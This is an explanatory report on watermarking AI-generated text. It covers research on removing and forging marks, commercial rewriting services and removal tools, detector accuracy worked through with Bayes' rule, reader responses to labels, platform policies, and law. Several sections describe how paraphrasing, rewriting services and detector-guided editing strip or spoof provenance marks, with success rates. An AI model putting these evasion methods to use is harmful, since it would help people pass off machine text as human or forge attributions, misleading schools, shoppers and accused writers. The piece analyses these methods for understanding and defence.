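The theorem doesn't establish how many changes an attacker needs. The attack's running time depends on how quickly the text loses all trace of its starting point, and nobody can calculate that for real prose. In the toy example this happened quickly because each word could change independently. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that real texts behave this way. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits would produce muddled mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict judge of quality would reject. A commenter on Aaronson's post adds that the proof seems to allow the attacker's time to grow with the number of good answers, and doubts that such an attacker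 counts as efficient.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 write texts for school, news and fiction prompts, using three watermarks. Seven attack programs then altered the texts over 100 to 1,000 steps. Some programs changed a word at a time, and others rewrote sentences or whole documents.

To test whether altered texts lost all trace of their origin, researchers took two starting texts for the same prompt, altered one, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If no trace remained, the model would have been right half the time. Llama was right in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models correctly identified the origin in the rest. Yet rewriting sentence by sentence removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, so a text can lose its watermark while its origin is still recognizable.

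The second assumption, that an attacker can judge quality, also proved weak. People compared 795 altered texts with the originals, and the researchers checked how well automatic judges matched their judgments. The best judge scored 77% on F1, a measure that counts both wrong approvals and missed ones, and such errors add up over hundreds of steps.

On average, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts. Ten volunteers reviewed samples of these successes and judged about 60% of them worse than the originals. Excluding those lowers the success rate to about 10%. Results for individual attacks ranged from zero to 49%. An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at its lowest point would have succeeded 36% of the time, before any check on quality. A public detector would therefore help even this crude method. One program took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours per text.

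These results show that one all-purpose attack works poorly, but removal may still be easy by other means. Sander and colleagues, who tested watermarks closer to the ones providers use, found that paraphrasing by a language model removed almost all of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only watermarks that change the model's word probabilities, which can leave a stronger mark, and used a more lenient detection threshold. The automatic judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expect both of their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

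### Marks in the meaning of sentences

Rewording removes a watermark made of word choices, so several research groups have tried to put the mark in the meaning of sentences. Software can convert a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar meanings close together. *SemTrace* (2026) describes an early scheme, SemStamp, which uses a secret key to divide this map into regions. The model redrafts each sentence until it falls in a permitted region. "The grinder is quiet" and "It makes very little noise" lie close together, so a reworded sentence will often stay in its region.

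Discarding drafts takes extra computation and changes what the model writes. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMark*, report that earlier schemes of this kind often distorted the text significantly and offered few guarantees about what the mark would survive. Newer designs try to fix this:

- Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, tie the random numbers behind each word choice to clusters of similar meanings, which leaves the model's probabilities intact. In their tests the mark held up under strong paraphrasing better than marks based on wording alone.
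- Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, combine the meaning of each token with that of its context. Their mark is especially good at surviving translation, but the text stays competitive in quality only when the mark is fairly weak.
- Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, use the key to choose a direction on the map, and the model picks sentences that move the document's total furthest in that direction. A total doesn't depend on order, so rearranging the sentences has no effect on it.

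Any scheme that marks whole sentences is less reliable on short texts. Our shopper's review has perhaps eight sentences. If the permitted regions cover half the map, all eight sentences of an unmarked review would land in them by chance once in 256 reviews, and at least seven would about once in 28. To keep false positives to 1%, a detector would therefore have to require all eight, and rewording that moved a single sentence out of its region would hide the mark. In an article of 40 sentences, the mark would still be obvious after rewording displaced five, because fewer than one unmarked article in a million would have 35 or more sentences in permitted regions.

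A mark in a text's meaning also works only against people who want to keep that meaning. Zhang and colleagues' proof applies to these schemes too, since their attacker needs only an equally good text. A seller of fake reviews hardly cares whether a review praises the grinder's motor or its burrs. Aaronson thinks marking meaning "actually seems to work", though without theoretical guarantees, and hopes it will make removal much harder. Marking meaning is still a research project. Google's and Anthropic's watermarks depend on wording, as does the one OpenAI announced in October for users in the EU.

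### How often people disguise machine text

Text watermarks are too new for anyone to have measured how often people remove them. Classifiers have been in use for years, so how people respond to them is the best guide available.

Many people evidently don't hide their AI use. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (July 2026) reported that half of the student work Turnitin assessed showed at least some evidence of AI writing. Turnitin sells detection software to schools. Some of those students had permission to use AI, and some of the results must be mistakes, but the figure suggests that schools that check for machine text still receive a lot of it in recognisable form.

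Mowshowitz also observes that almost nobody revises a text until Pangram passes it. This is weak evidence, though, because it is an anecdote and he never hears of people who disguise their text well enough to avoid getting caught.

Counting only detected cases can understate how many people try to hide AI use, because disguised text is harder to detect. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini rewrite 642 published abstracts in three ways each, then put the results through a commercial rewriting service. Among rewrites of recent abstracts, the detector Pangram missed 13.5% before the service altered them and 96.6% afterwards. If students handed in 1,000 AI-written essays, 300 of them disguised, and Pangram missed the same percentages, it would flag about 606 of the undisguised essays and 10 of the disguised ones. Disguised essays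 would make up less than 2% of those flagged, compared with 30% of those handed in.

Students also provide direct evidence against Mowshowitz. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes apps that scan a student's work before he submits it and let him rewrite whatever looks like AI. Even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium versions because they fear a false accusation. Karr and colleagues' results suggest the fear is reasonable. Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that Gemini had only been asked to improve, although the instructions allowed more than grammar corrections. A student who has a chatbot polish his own work may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write everything and then disguises the result.

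### The market for rewriting

Nobody knows how many people use rewriting services. Shimabukuro (2026) finds no audited count, only customer totals that the companies report themselves. But the services are easy to find. According to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), videos promoting them are all over TikTok and YouTube, and established education companies have begun to advertise similarly. *DAMAGE* (2025) notes that most of the marketing targets students, while some services target marketers who generate hundreds of blog posts to rank higher in search engines.

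Surveys don't give a reliable number either. In a survey of 1,003 American college students (Dartmouth, 2026), few admitted using AI to cut corners but many thought their peers did, so at least some of them must be wrong about themselves or their peers.

Besides requiring a subscription, rewriting services can introduce errors. In *Humanized but Still True*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked the output of 11 commercial services for numbers, names and quoted phrases. Depending on the service, 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any of these had at least one changed or dropped. Most of the changes were to words inside quotation marks, but ten of the services also damaged a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents that had one. A student has to spend time finding these errors or risk submitting an essay that misquotes its sources, while a seller of fake reviews has little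 reason to care about them.

People who try to hide AI use may not succeed either. Commercial classifiers gave the 11 services' output average scores from 0.13 to 0.96, where 1 means certainly human. Wang and colleagues also tried a newer kind of detector, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a question. It caught 57% of texts rewritten by a free open-weight model, at a false positive rate of 5%, while four older detectors caught between 5% and 20%. A student can test his essay against a current classifier, but the school may still have the essay when a better classifier appears. A better watermark detector is less of a risk to him, because it can't recover a mark that rewriting has destroyed.

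### What people did after August 2026

Anthropic's announcement gave people a reason to look specifically for ways to remove a watermark. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, cites a Business Insider report that American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Guillaume Meyer spent about five hours on the first version of his watermark remover. It had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August.

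These numbers measure curiosity better than use. A 60% rise in searches could start from a very small number, and giving a project a star takes one click. Even if every star came from a regular user, 14,000 people would be a tiny share of the hundreds of millions who use chatbots. No figures show how many marked texts people have put through such tools.

No one outside Anthropic knows how well the removal tools work. Meyer doesn't guarantee that his removes the mark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), which summarises a Bleeping Computer investigation, reports that developers couldn't verify their claims because Anthropic hadn't released its detection methods. Many of the tools focused on deleting metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so a student who relied on such a tool would hand in an essay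 with the mark intact. If the school also learned that he had used the tool, it would have evidence that Claude processed the text and that he tried to hide it.

As long as detectors stay restricted, the student can't find out whether removal worked, whereas with a classifier he can check for himself.

### When removal takes one click

If removing the mark becomes easy, effort will no longer deter people. In the earlier example, a student gained from evading if his chance of getting caught was above one in 60. If software cut the work from ten minutes to ten seconds, the threshold would be one in 3,600, and almost any checking would make evasion worthwhile. Shimabukuro reports that people already share free instructions for rewriting text with general-purpose chatbots, so a student may not need a separate service.

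A bigger change would come if ordinary writing software routinely rewrote text. Many users would then remove the mark without meaning to, so its absence would not show whether they meant to hide AI use. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end", according to The Star. She wants teachers to accept that people and AI will produce most future writing together. Her company sells AI writing tools and would benefit if teachers accepted this, but she may well be right about where writing software is heading.

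凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a person who told Business Insider that under European law, a removal tool that uses AI to regenerate text may itself have to mark the result. The same reasoning would apply to a writing assistant. If Anthropic and the assistant's maker both complied, the text would lose Claude's mark but gain the assistant's, and anyone with the right detector could still trace it. However, the exemption for standard editing may leave a gap, because an assistant could replace enough words to destroy a mark while its maker calls the work polishing.

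A mainstream company with European customers has much to lose by ignoring this duty, while an anonymous developer who gives away a program has very little. A user who runs that program on his own computer is even harder for regulators to reach. Mowshowitz notes that the European rules set no minimum size, so regulators could in theory act against even tiny open models that don't mark their text, but he doesn't expect them to.

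### What the law can do about removal tools

The AI Act places no duty on people who only make removal tools, so Edwards looks for other rules that might apply. When she read Anthropic's consumer terms in August, they didn't explicitly mention watermarks, but they forbade "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", which could cover removal. However, people who lose an account often open another under a different name.

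It is a crime in Britain to make or supply hacking tools, and many other countries have similar laws. Edwards thinks a watermark remover probably doesn't count, because the offence concerns unauthorised access to computers and attacks that overload them, and prosecutors would have to prove intent. Every text editor can strip metadata, and she does it herself before posting documents online. Prosecutors must also consider the public interest, and she expects them to be less sympathetic to a developer who makes money from the tool.

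From 2027, California will require large online platforms not to strip provenance marks from the content they host, where technically feasible. The law doesn't cover text, so it won't help shoppers identify AI-written text. It also contains no criminal penalties for individual developers.

The law can do more about people who use removal tools to deceive. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat evidence that someone used such a tool as "quite a smoking gun". If investigators already suspect a seller of posting fake reviews, a receipt for a removal service would make it hard for him to claim that he forgot to mention the AI. A student who pays for a monthly subscription also leaves a payment record, but his school usually has no power to search for it.

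### Who has to make the effort

The burden does shift for casual users, who use a chatbot because it is convenient and have little to lose if someone notices, such as a customer who wants help with a review or an office worker who pastes an answer into an email. Most of them won't look for a removal tool, let alone check the result for altered facts. The Turnitin figure suggests that many students behave the same way even when they have something to lose. But if writing software begins to remove marks automatically, these users' text will lose its marks without any effort on their part.

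To remove the mark, a motivated individual, such as a student who could fail a course, must spend some minutes or $10 to $20 a month, risk errors in his text, and hope that the mark is gone. Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to make cheating "more expensive or inconvenient", but say they won't stop a determined attacker. Students already pay to scan their essays, which shows that many people will accept this much inconvenience when they know someone is checking. A school might still benefit, because some students will give up and others will make mistakes.

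Removing the marks adds little work for an organised campaign, which can spend a few hours on a removal tool and then use it on thousands of texts. A seller of fake reviews could avoid even that work by generating them with an unmarked model. There are no good figures on how many spammers and marketers do either, and careless ones may still paste marked text straight from a chatbot.

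## What a mark or its absence tells a reader

Suppose the shop gets access to every large provider's detector and shows our shopper the result for each review. What she can conclude depends on how accurate the test is and what share of reviews machines write. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### From a test result to a probability

If chatbots wrote 500 of the shop's 1,000 reviews and people wrote the rest, detectors would flag 170 of the machine-written ones, based on the earlier estimate that they find a mark in about 34% of machine-written text. If they also wrongly flagged 1% of human-written text, they would flag 5 of the human reviews. A flagged review would then have a 97% chance (170 out of 175) of being machine-written.

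The other 825 reviews show no mark, but chatbots wrote 330 of them, or 40%. Finding no mark therefore lowers the shopper's chance of facing a machine-written review only from 50% to 40%.

Bayes' rule does the same count with probabilities instead of reviews:

0.34 × 0.5 / (0.34 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97

The top line is the share of all reviews that are both machine-written and flagged. The bottom line adds the share that are human-written and flagged.

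The same calculation is quicker with odds. Here the odds that a text is machine-written start at 1 to 1. Detectors find a mark in 34% of machine text and 1% of human text, so a found mark multiplies the odds by 34. They find nothing in 66% of machine text and 99% of human text, so a clean result lowers the odds by only a third. The table shows how the answer changes with the starting share and the detection rate, with the false positive rate held at 1%.

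| Machine-written share | Machine text the detectors find | Chance of a machine if a mark is found | Chance of a machine if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 97% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 3% |
| 5% | 90% | 83% | 0.5% |

A mark can be informative even when detectors miss most machine-written text. If they found only one machine-written text in ten, a mark would still multiply the odds that a text is machine-written by ten, because human text so rarely triggers the test. The absence of a mark is strong evidence of human writing only when detectors find nearly all machine text, which would require almost every model to mark its output and almost every mark to survive.

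A stricter detection threshold makes a detected mark more reliable evidence of machine writing, but makes the absence of one slightly less reliable evidence of human writing. Suppose it cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 34% to 25%. If machines write 5% of the texts, the chance that a text with a detected mark is machine-written rises from 64% to 93%. But if machines write half of the texts, the chance that a text without a detected mark is machine-written also rises, from 40% to 43%.

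Nobody has a reliable figure for the starting share. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that a tool from the classifier company GPTZero flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. A rival company, Pangram, got 13.8% across all the items it scanned and about 26% for long ones, according to figures quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. Both companies sell detection, their classifiers make mistakes, and LinkedIn disputes such estimates, as Shibu (2026) notes in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*

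The 34% detection rate is too high for social media, because most posts are short. A detector finds perhaps 20% of marked posts of 50 tokens. If 42% of machine-written posts start out marked, only about 8% of all machine-written posts are traceable. If about 18% of social media posts are machine-written, finding a mark would raise the chance that a machine wrote the post from 18% to 64%, and finding none would lower it to 17%.

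A reader may also have reasons to suspect a particular text. A teacher might be 80% sure that a chatbot wrote an essay, because it sounds nothing like the student. At the 34% rate, a clean result should lower her estimate only to 73%. If she drops the case because the detector found nothing, she is giving the test far too much weight.

A missing mark is much more informative when the checker knows which model a person was supposed to use. The Claremont laboratory wants students to use its own marked model, so there a missing mark is the warning sign. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students do so and hand in long essays, and the detector finds 99% of the marks. Nine of their essays will show no mark, along with 99 of the other 100 students' essays. An essay without the mark therefore has a 92% chance of coming from a student who didn't use the laboratory's model.

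### What a genuine mark shows about the author

When the detector is right, a mark shows that a model chose many of the words. It doesn't show who had the ideas, whether a person checked them or whether they are true. Anthropic says that proofreading, translating, summarising and converting files can leave Claude's mark on a text whose ideas or data came from elsewhere.

A translator chooses the words of a text but none of its ideas. The grinder owner wrote her review in Portuguese, so every opinion in Claude's English version is hers. But a seller could have an unmarked model invent a review in Portuguese and then have Claude translate it, and that translation would carry the same mark as her review.

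With proofreading, whether the text carries a mark can depend on who types the corrections. Mowshowitz points out that a writer who lets Claude edit the text directly may end up with a mark, while one who asks Claude to list the errors and then fixes them himself won't. Both may have had the same help, so a reader who treats the mark as a measure of help would wrongly judge them differently.

An article can contain a mark because it quotes AI-generated text, even if its author wrote the rest. Mowshowitz expects his own posts to contain some of the signal because he quotes Claude and people who have used it. Suppose a journalist quotes 400 tokens of Claude's answers in a 1,600-token article about chatbots. If Claude's watermark is about as strong as OpenAI's, a detector that scored the whole article at a 1% false positive rate would flag it between a third and half of the time. A detector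 that returns a single score for the document can't take the quotation marks into account.

Many of the complaints in August 2026 were about this difference between producing the words and doing the work behind them. One Reddit user, quoted by Monash Lens, had supplied "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and regarded Claude as just the tool. Edwards reports that fiction writers complained especially loudly because they feared a misleading mark could wreck their reputations.

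How much a mark matters to a reader depends on what she values in the text. 404 Media argues that a person who picks a word can usually explain what he was going for, and that the choice draws on everything from his mood that day to a word his teacher liked. Such choices are a large part of a poem or a novel, so a mark is important to a reader who wants to know whether a poet chose her own words. Our shopper wants to know whether the reviewer has used the grinder, and she can't learn that from his choice between "quiet" and "silent".

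Monash Lens suggests asking whose ideas, perspectives and values drive the writing. That is a better question for most essays and research papers, but no detector can answer it. Todd Carpenter's article in The Scholarly Kitchen shows how detailed an honest answer can be. He dictated the article with speech recognition and corrected it with two Microsoft tools. He then used Claude to check facts and criticise the draft, and Google's Gemini to find a reference. He says AI wrote none of the article in the usual sense.

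### Why second-language writers are more exposed

Monash Lens and Carpenter both approve of researchers using AI to put their work into fluent English. But if readers treat a mark as a sign of poor work, the harm falls mostly on people who write in a second language.

Distrust of marked text could harm people who write in a second language more than others. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 300 of them from second-language authors. Of those authors, 60% have a marked model polish their English throughout, compared with 20% of the other 700, and the detector finds 90% of the marks. It flags 162 papers by second-language authors and 126 by the rest, so second-language authors wrote 30% of the papers but 56% of the flagged ones. If the papers are equally good, an editor who trusts marked papers less will mostly be penalising authors for writing in a second language.

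Telling readers about the help doesn't fully solve this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people were trusted less after they disclosed using AI, whether or not participants had already suspected it. A researcher who explains in a footnote that Claude translated her paper gives readers the context that the mark leaves out, but she may still lose some of their trust.

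### Forged marks and false accusations

Spoofing means making text appear to carry a provider's mark when that provider's model did not write it. People can do this in several ways, some of which take hardly any skill.

The easiest way to make a mark mislead readers is to change the meaning of a text that already has one. Suppose Claude writes a 200-token notice about a grinder, ending with the claim that the machine is safe for children, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". If the detector tests each token together with the four before it, the change spoils at most five of about 200 tests. More than 97% of the signal remains, so the detector would still attribute the notice to Claude, even though its main claim is now the opposite of what Claude wrote.

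Forging a mark on entirely new text is harder. A forger could use a stolen key, or learn from a detector which word sequences raise the score, as VOW demonstrates. The forger could then make it look as if Claude wrote a racist pamphlet or instructions for a crime.

Someone can discredit a writer without forging a mark. He can ask Claude to reword a page of her novel, post the new version as an excerpt and invite people to test it. The detector would correctly find Claude's mark, but the claim that she wrote the page would be false. She can defend herself by producing the original, if people are still paying attention by then. A co-author could also harm her accidentally by pasting Claude's sentences into a shared draft.

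A detector's chance errors can also lead to false accusations. Suppose a student hands in 40 essays during her degree, and her university tests each one with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate. If the errors are independent, she has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. At a rate of one in 100,000, her chance falls to one in 2,500. A university that tests every essay therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a reader who checks one suspicious text.

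People seem to think less about real pictures being labeled as AI-generated than about fakes being missed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports on focus groups about visible labels on AI-generated images. Half of the participants worried more about unlabeled fakes than about mislabeled real pictures, and a few were surprised that a real picture could be labeled by mistake. Others worried that artists might be falsely accused, and one group wanted a way to appeal.

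Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China's labelling rules penalise both removing labels and labelling human work as AI-generated. The European duty to mark text applies to providers of AI systems, so a person who falsely marks someone else's writing as AI-generated would more likely be liable under other laws, such as those on defamation or fraud.

### How people respond to labels

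A hidden watermark affects readers only after somebody tests the text and tells them the result. The experiments so far have tested visible labels, many of them on images, rather than text watermarks. They can suggest how our shopper might react if the shop labeled marked reviews.

In the study with the best sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults in Britain an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may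 shrink as the technology becomes familiar. The survey took place in mid-2024, when far fewer people used chatbots.

An American experiment, also with data from 2024, found that labeling a message as AI-written did not significantly change how persuasive it was. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 people an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift differed by 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, well within the range expected by chance, even though 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The labels also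 made no significant difference to ratings of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

The wording of the labels may explain part of the disagreement. The American label's "expert AI model" sounds more reassuring than the British label, which said only that ChatGPT generated the text. The American team had also corrected the factual errors in its messages. A shop's label would probably read more like the British one.

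A Chinese experiment, Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, produced a more worrying result. It had 433 people rate eight short GPT-4 posts about health and food, four of them true and four repeating known rumours. A red warning that software had detected AI lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable. With so few posts, the result could depend on the particular examples. If it holds up elsewhere, labelling machine-written health advice would make readers worse at judging it.

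Labels on images have had clearer effects. In two experiments using only misleading AI-generated pictures, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share them by 0.15 and 0.11. These are small to moderate improvements. But in two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made people less willing to believe and share political news even when it was true.

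*That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested how labels on AI-generated pictures affect whether people believe the claims that come with them. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts that paired real or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims. When a false claim came with an AI-generated picture, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But labels also made them more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels, on a standard measure where zero means guessing. People kept relying on the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong.

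These participants treated a label about how someone made a picture as evidence about whether the post was true. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a watermark. They may also assume that AI wrote the whole text. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" partly because they take the label to mean full automation. But a text can carry a watermark when AI only translated or edited it. If the shop labels marked reviews at all, "AI may have written, edited or translated this" would be more accurate than "AI-generated".

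### Credibility by omission

A label on some items can change how people see the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when only some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people rated the headlines without one as more accurate. Readers apparently assumed that someone had checked those and found nothing wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

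Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts with pictures, six real and six made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures carried a label. People rated their confidence that the pictured event had happened on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels lowered that confidence by about 9 points, while confidence in the pictures without labels rose by about 2 points, or 0.057 standard deviations. The larger experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled items seem more authentic.

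Some increase in confidence is reasonable, for the same reason that our shopper's estimate fell from 50% to 40%. In the German experiment, half of all the pictures involved AI, but only three of the nine without labels did. Someone who knew those numbers should have become noticeably more confident in the unlabelled pictures, but the average participant's confidence rose much less. Most of the increase also seems to have been for real pictures, where it was justified, although the experiment was too small to be sure.

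Fakes that escape the label are dangerous because even a small gain in credibility adds up across millions of posts. With text, far more would escape. If a shop labelled every review in which it found a mark, then at the 34% rate about two thirds of the machine-written reviews would have no label, including careful sellers' fakes. Pennycook's team found one remedy: putting a "verified" label on headlines that fact-checkers had confirmed. The shop could similarly show which reviewers had bought the grinder and label the others "unverified".

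People can also lose trust in what they read when they know some of it is machine-written but can't tell which parts. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, people trusted hosts less when they believed AI had written the profile, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Psychologists call this the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* argues that Amazon is such a mixture, because a reader can suspect any title and has no sure way to check. A page of coffee grinder reviews is another, and if the shop labels some reviews as machine-written, it reminds shoppers that others may be too.

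### Dismissing real text as fake

When people know that machines can produce convincing fakes, a person caught by genuine evidence can claim it was machine-made. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. For example, if a newspaper publishes a leaked email in which a minister promises a contract to a friend, the minister can say that a chatbot wrote it.

Testing the email for a watermark would do little to show whether it is real. If readers thought it equally likely that the email was real or machine-written, finding no watermark would lower the chance that a machine wrote it only from 50% to 40%, and by less if the email was short. Even if nearly all chatbots marked their text, a careful forger would use one that didn't, so the lack of a watermark would not rule out a forgery. The newspaper would do better to produce the mail server's records or a second recipient.

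A watermark could even help the minister. If the email was in Portuguese and the newspaper had Claude translate it, the published version would carry a genuine mark. So would a copy that one of his supporters had Claude reword and then spread online. He could invite everyone to test either version. The newspaper could respond by publishing the original and saying how it made the translation, but that takes longer to explain than a test result.

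It is unclear whether labels make people more suspicious in general. In the British experiment, the AI label did not increase concern about misinformation in online news, which suggests that one labelled article doesn't damage trust in other news. Wrong labels may do more harm. Many participants in the focus groups on image labels said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw wrong ones. One group agreed that false labels on historic photographs could make people doubt events such as the Holocaust. These are opinions about hypothetical errors, but liars would have reason to exploit them.

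### What platforms do

The parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites found no major platform filtering by watermarks, and none is known to have since started filtering or ranking posts by text watermarks. Platforms do use marks on images. The law firm RPC, in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, names LinkedIn and Meta among the companies adopting C2PA. Another firm, Reed Smith, says platforms often combine automated detection with what users disclose, and results can vary considerably between detection tools.

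*Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that LinkedIn, Snapchat, YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Google and Reddit recently introduced measures to limit, label or demote content made entirely by AI. Snapchat, for example, stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed.

LinkedIn has gone furthest with text. On 30 July it added a button that lets users report a post that "seems like AI slop", and Fortune (2026) reported in late August that a million people had clicked it. LinkedIn also targets obvious signs of machine style, such as "it's not X, it's Y", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. Posts it considers generic mostly stay within the author's own network. TechCentral.ie reports that the visibility of such content has dropped 40% and that LinkedIn will notify authors when other members flag their posts.

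LinkedIn says it tagged generic content correctly 94% of the time in early tests, but The Decoder points out that it hasn't said how often it wrongly tags legitimate posts. Suppose it catches 94% of generic posts and wrongly tags 5% of the others. If one post in five is generic, about one in six tagged posts would be legitimate. People who naturally write in the style LinkedIn penalises would be wrongly tagged more often than others.

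A watermark wouldn't penalise anyone for their natural style, but it would be a poor basis for the rule Gupta describes, under which content keeps its reach if a real person shaped it. A watermark detector can't determine whether a person did, so using it to enforce the rule would also demote honest translations. A platform could use the mark as one signal among several, but would still have to judge the post itself.

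### Schools, publishers and courts

Schools can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but there is little public evidence of how they use it or what happens to a student when it finds a mark. A mark in a long essay is a good reason to ask the student how he wrote it. Whether he broke a rule depends on the assignment. If the teacher allowed students to translate their work with AI, that could honestly explain the mark. If she banned AI altogether, the mark is strong evidence against him, provided the school has used a strict threshold and considered whether the mark came from quotations or shared drafts.

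A mark could help academic publishers check whether authors follow their rules on AI use. Carpenter's article in The Scholarly Kitchen names Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley among the many publishers with such policies, and says that disclosure has become best practice. An editor could test a manuscript for a mark and compare the result with the author's statement. A mark would add nothing if the author had disclosed that Claude polished the English, but if she had stated that she used no AI, it would give the editor a reason to ask her about it. The test checks whether the author was honest about her methods, and the editor and reviewers still have to judge the research. An author who used an unmarked model and disclosed nothing would still pass the test.

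Courts have no settled rules yet on what a text watermark proves. Edwards thinks they should treat it only as evidence of where a text came from, not of whether the text is lawful or true. She compares it with vehicle registration. The registered keeper of a car may not have been driving it at the time of an accident, but the register is still a useful starting point in law. Similarly, if a disputed letter carried a mark, a court could accept that Claude had probably processed the text and then let the person who signed it explain how.
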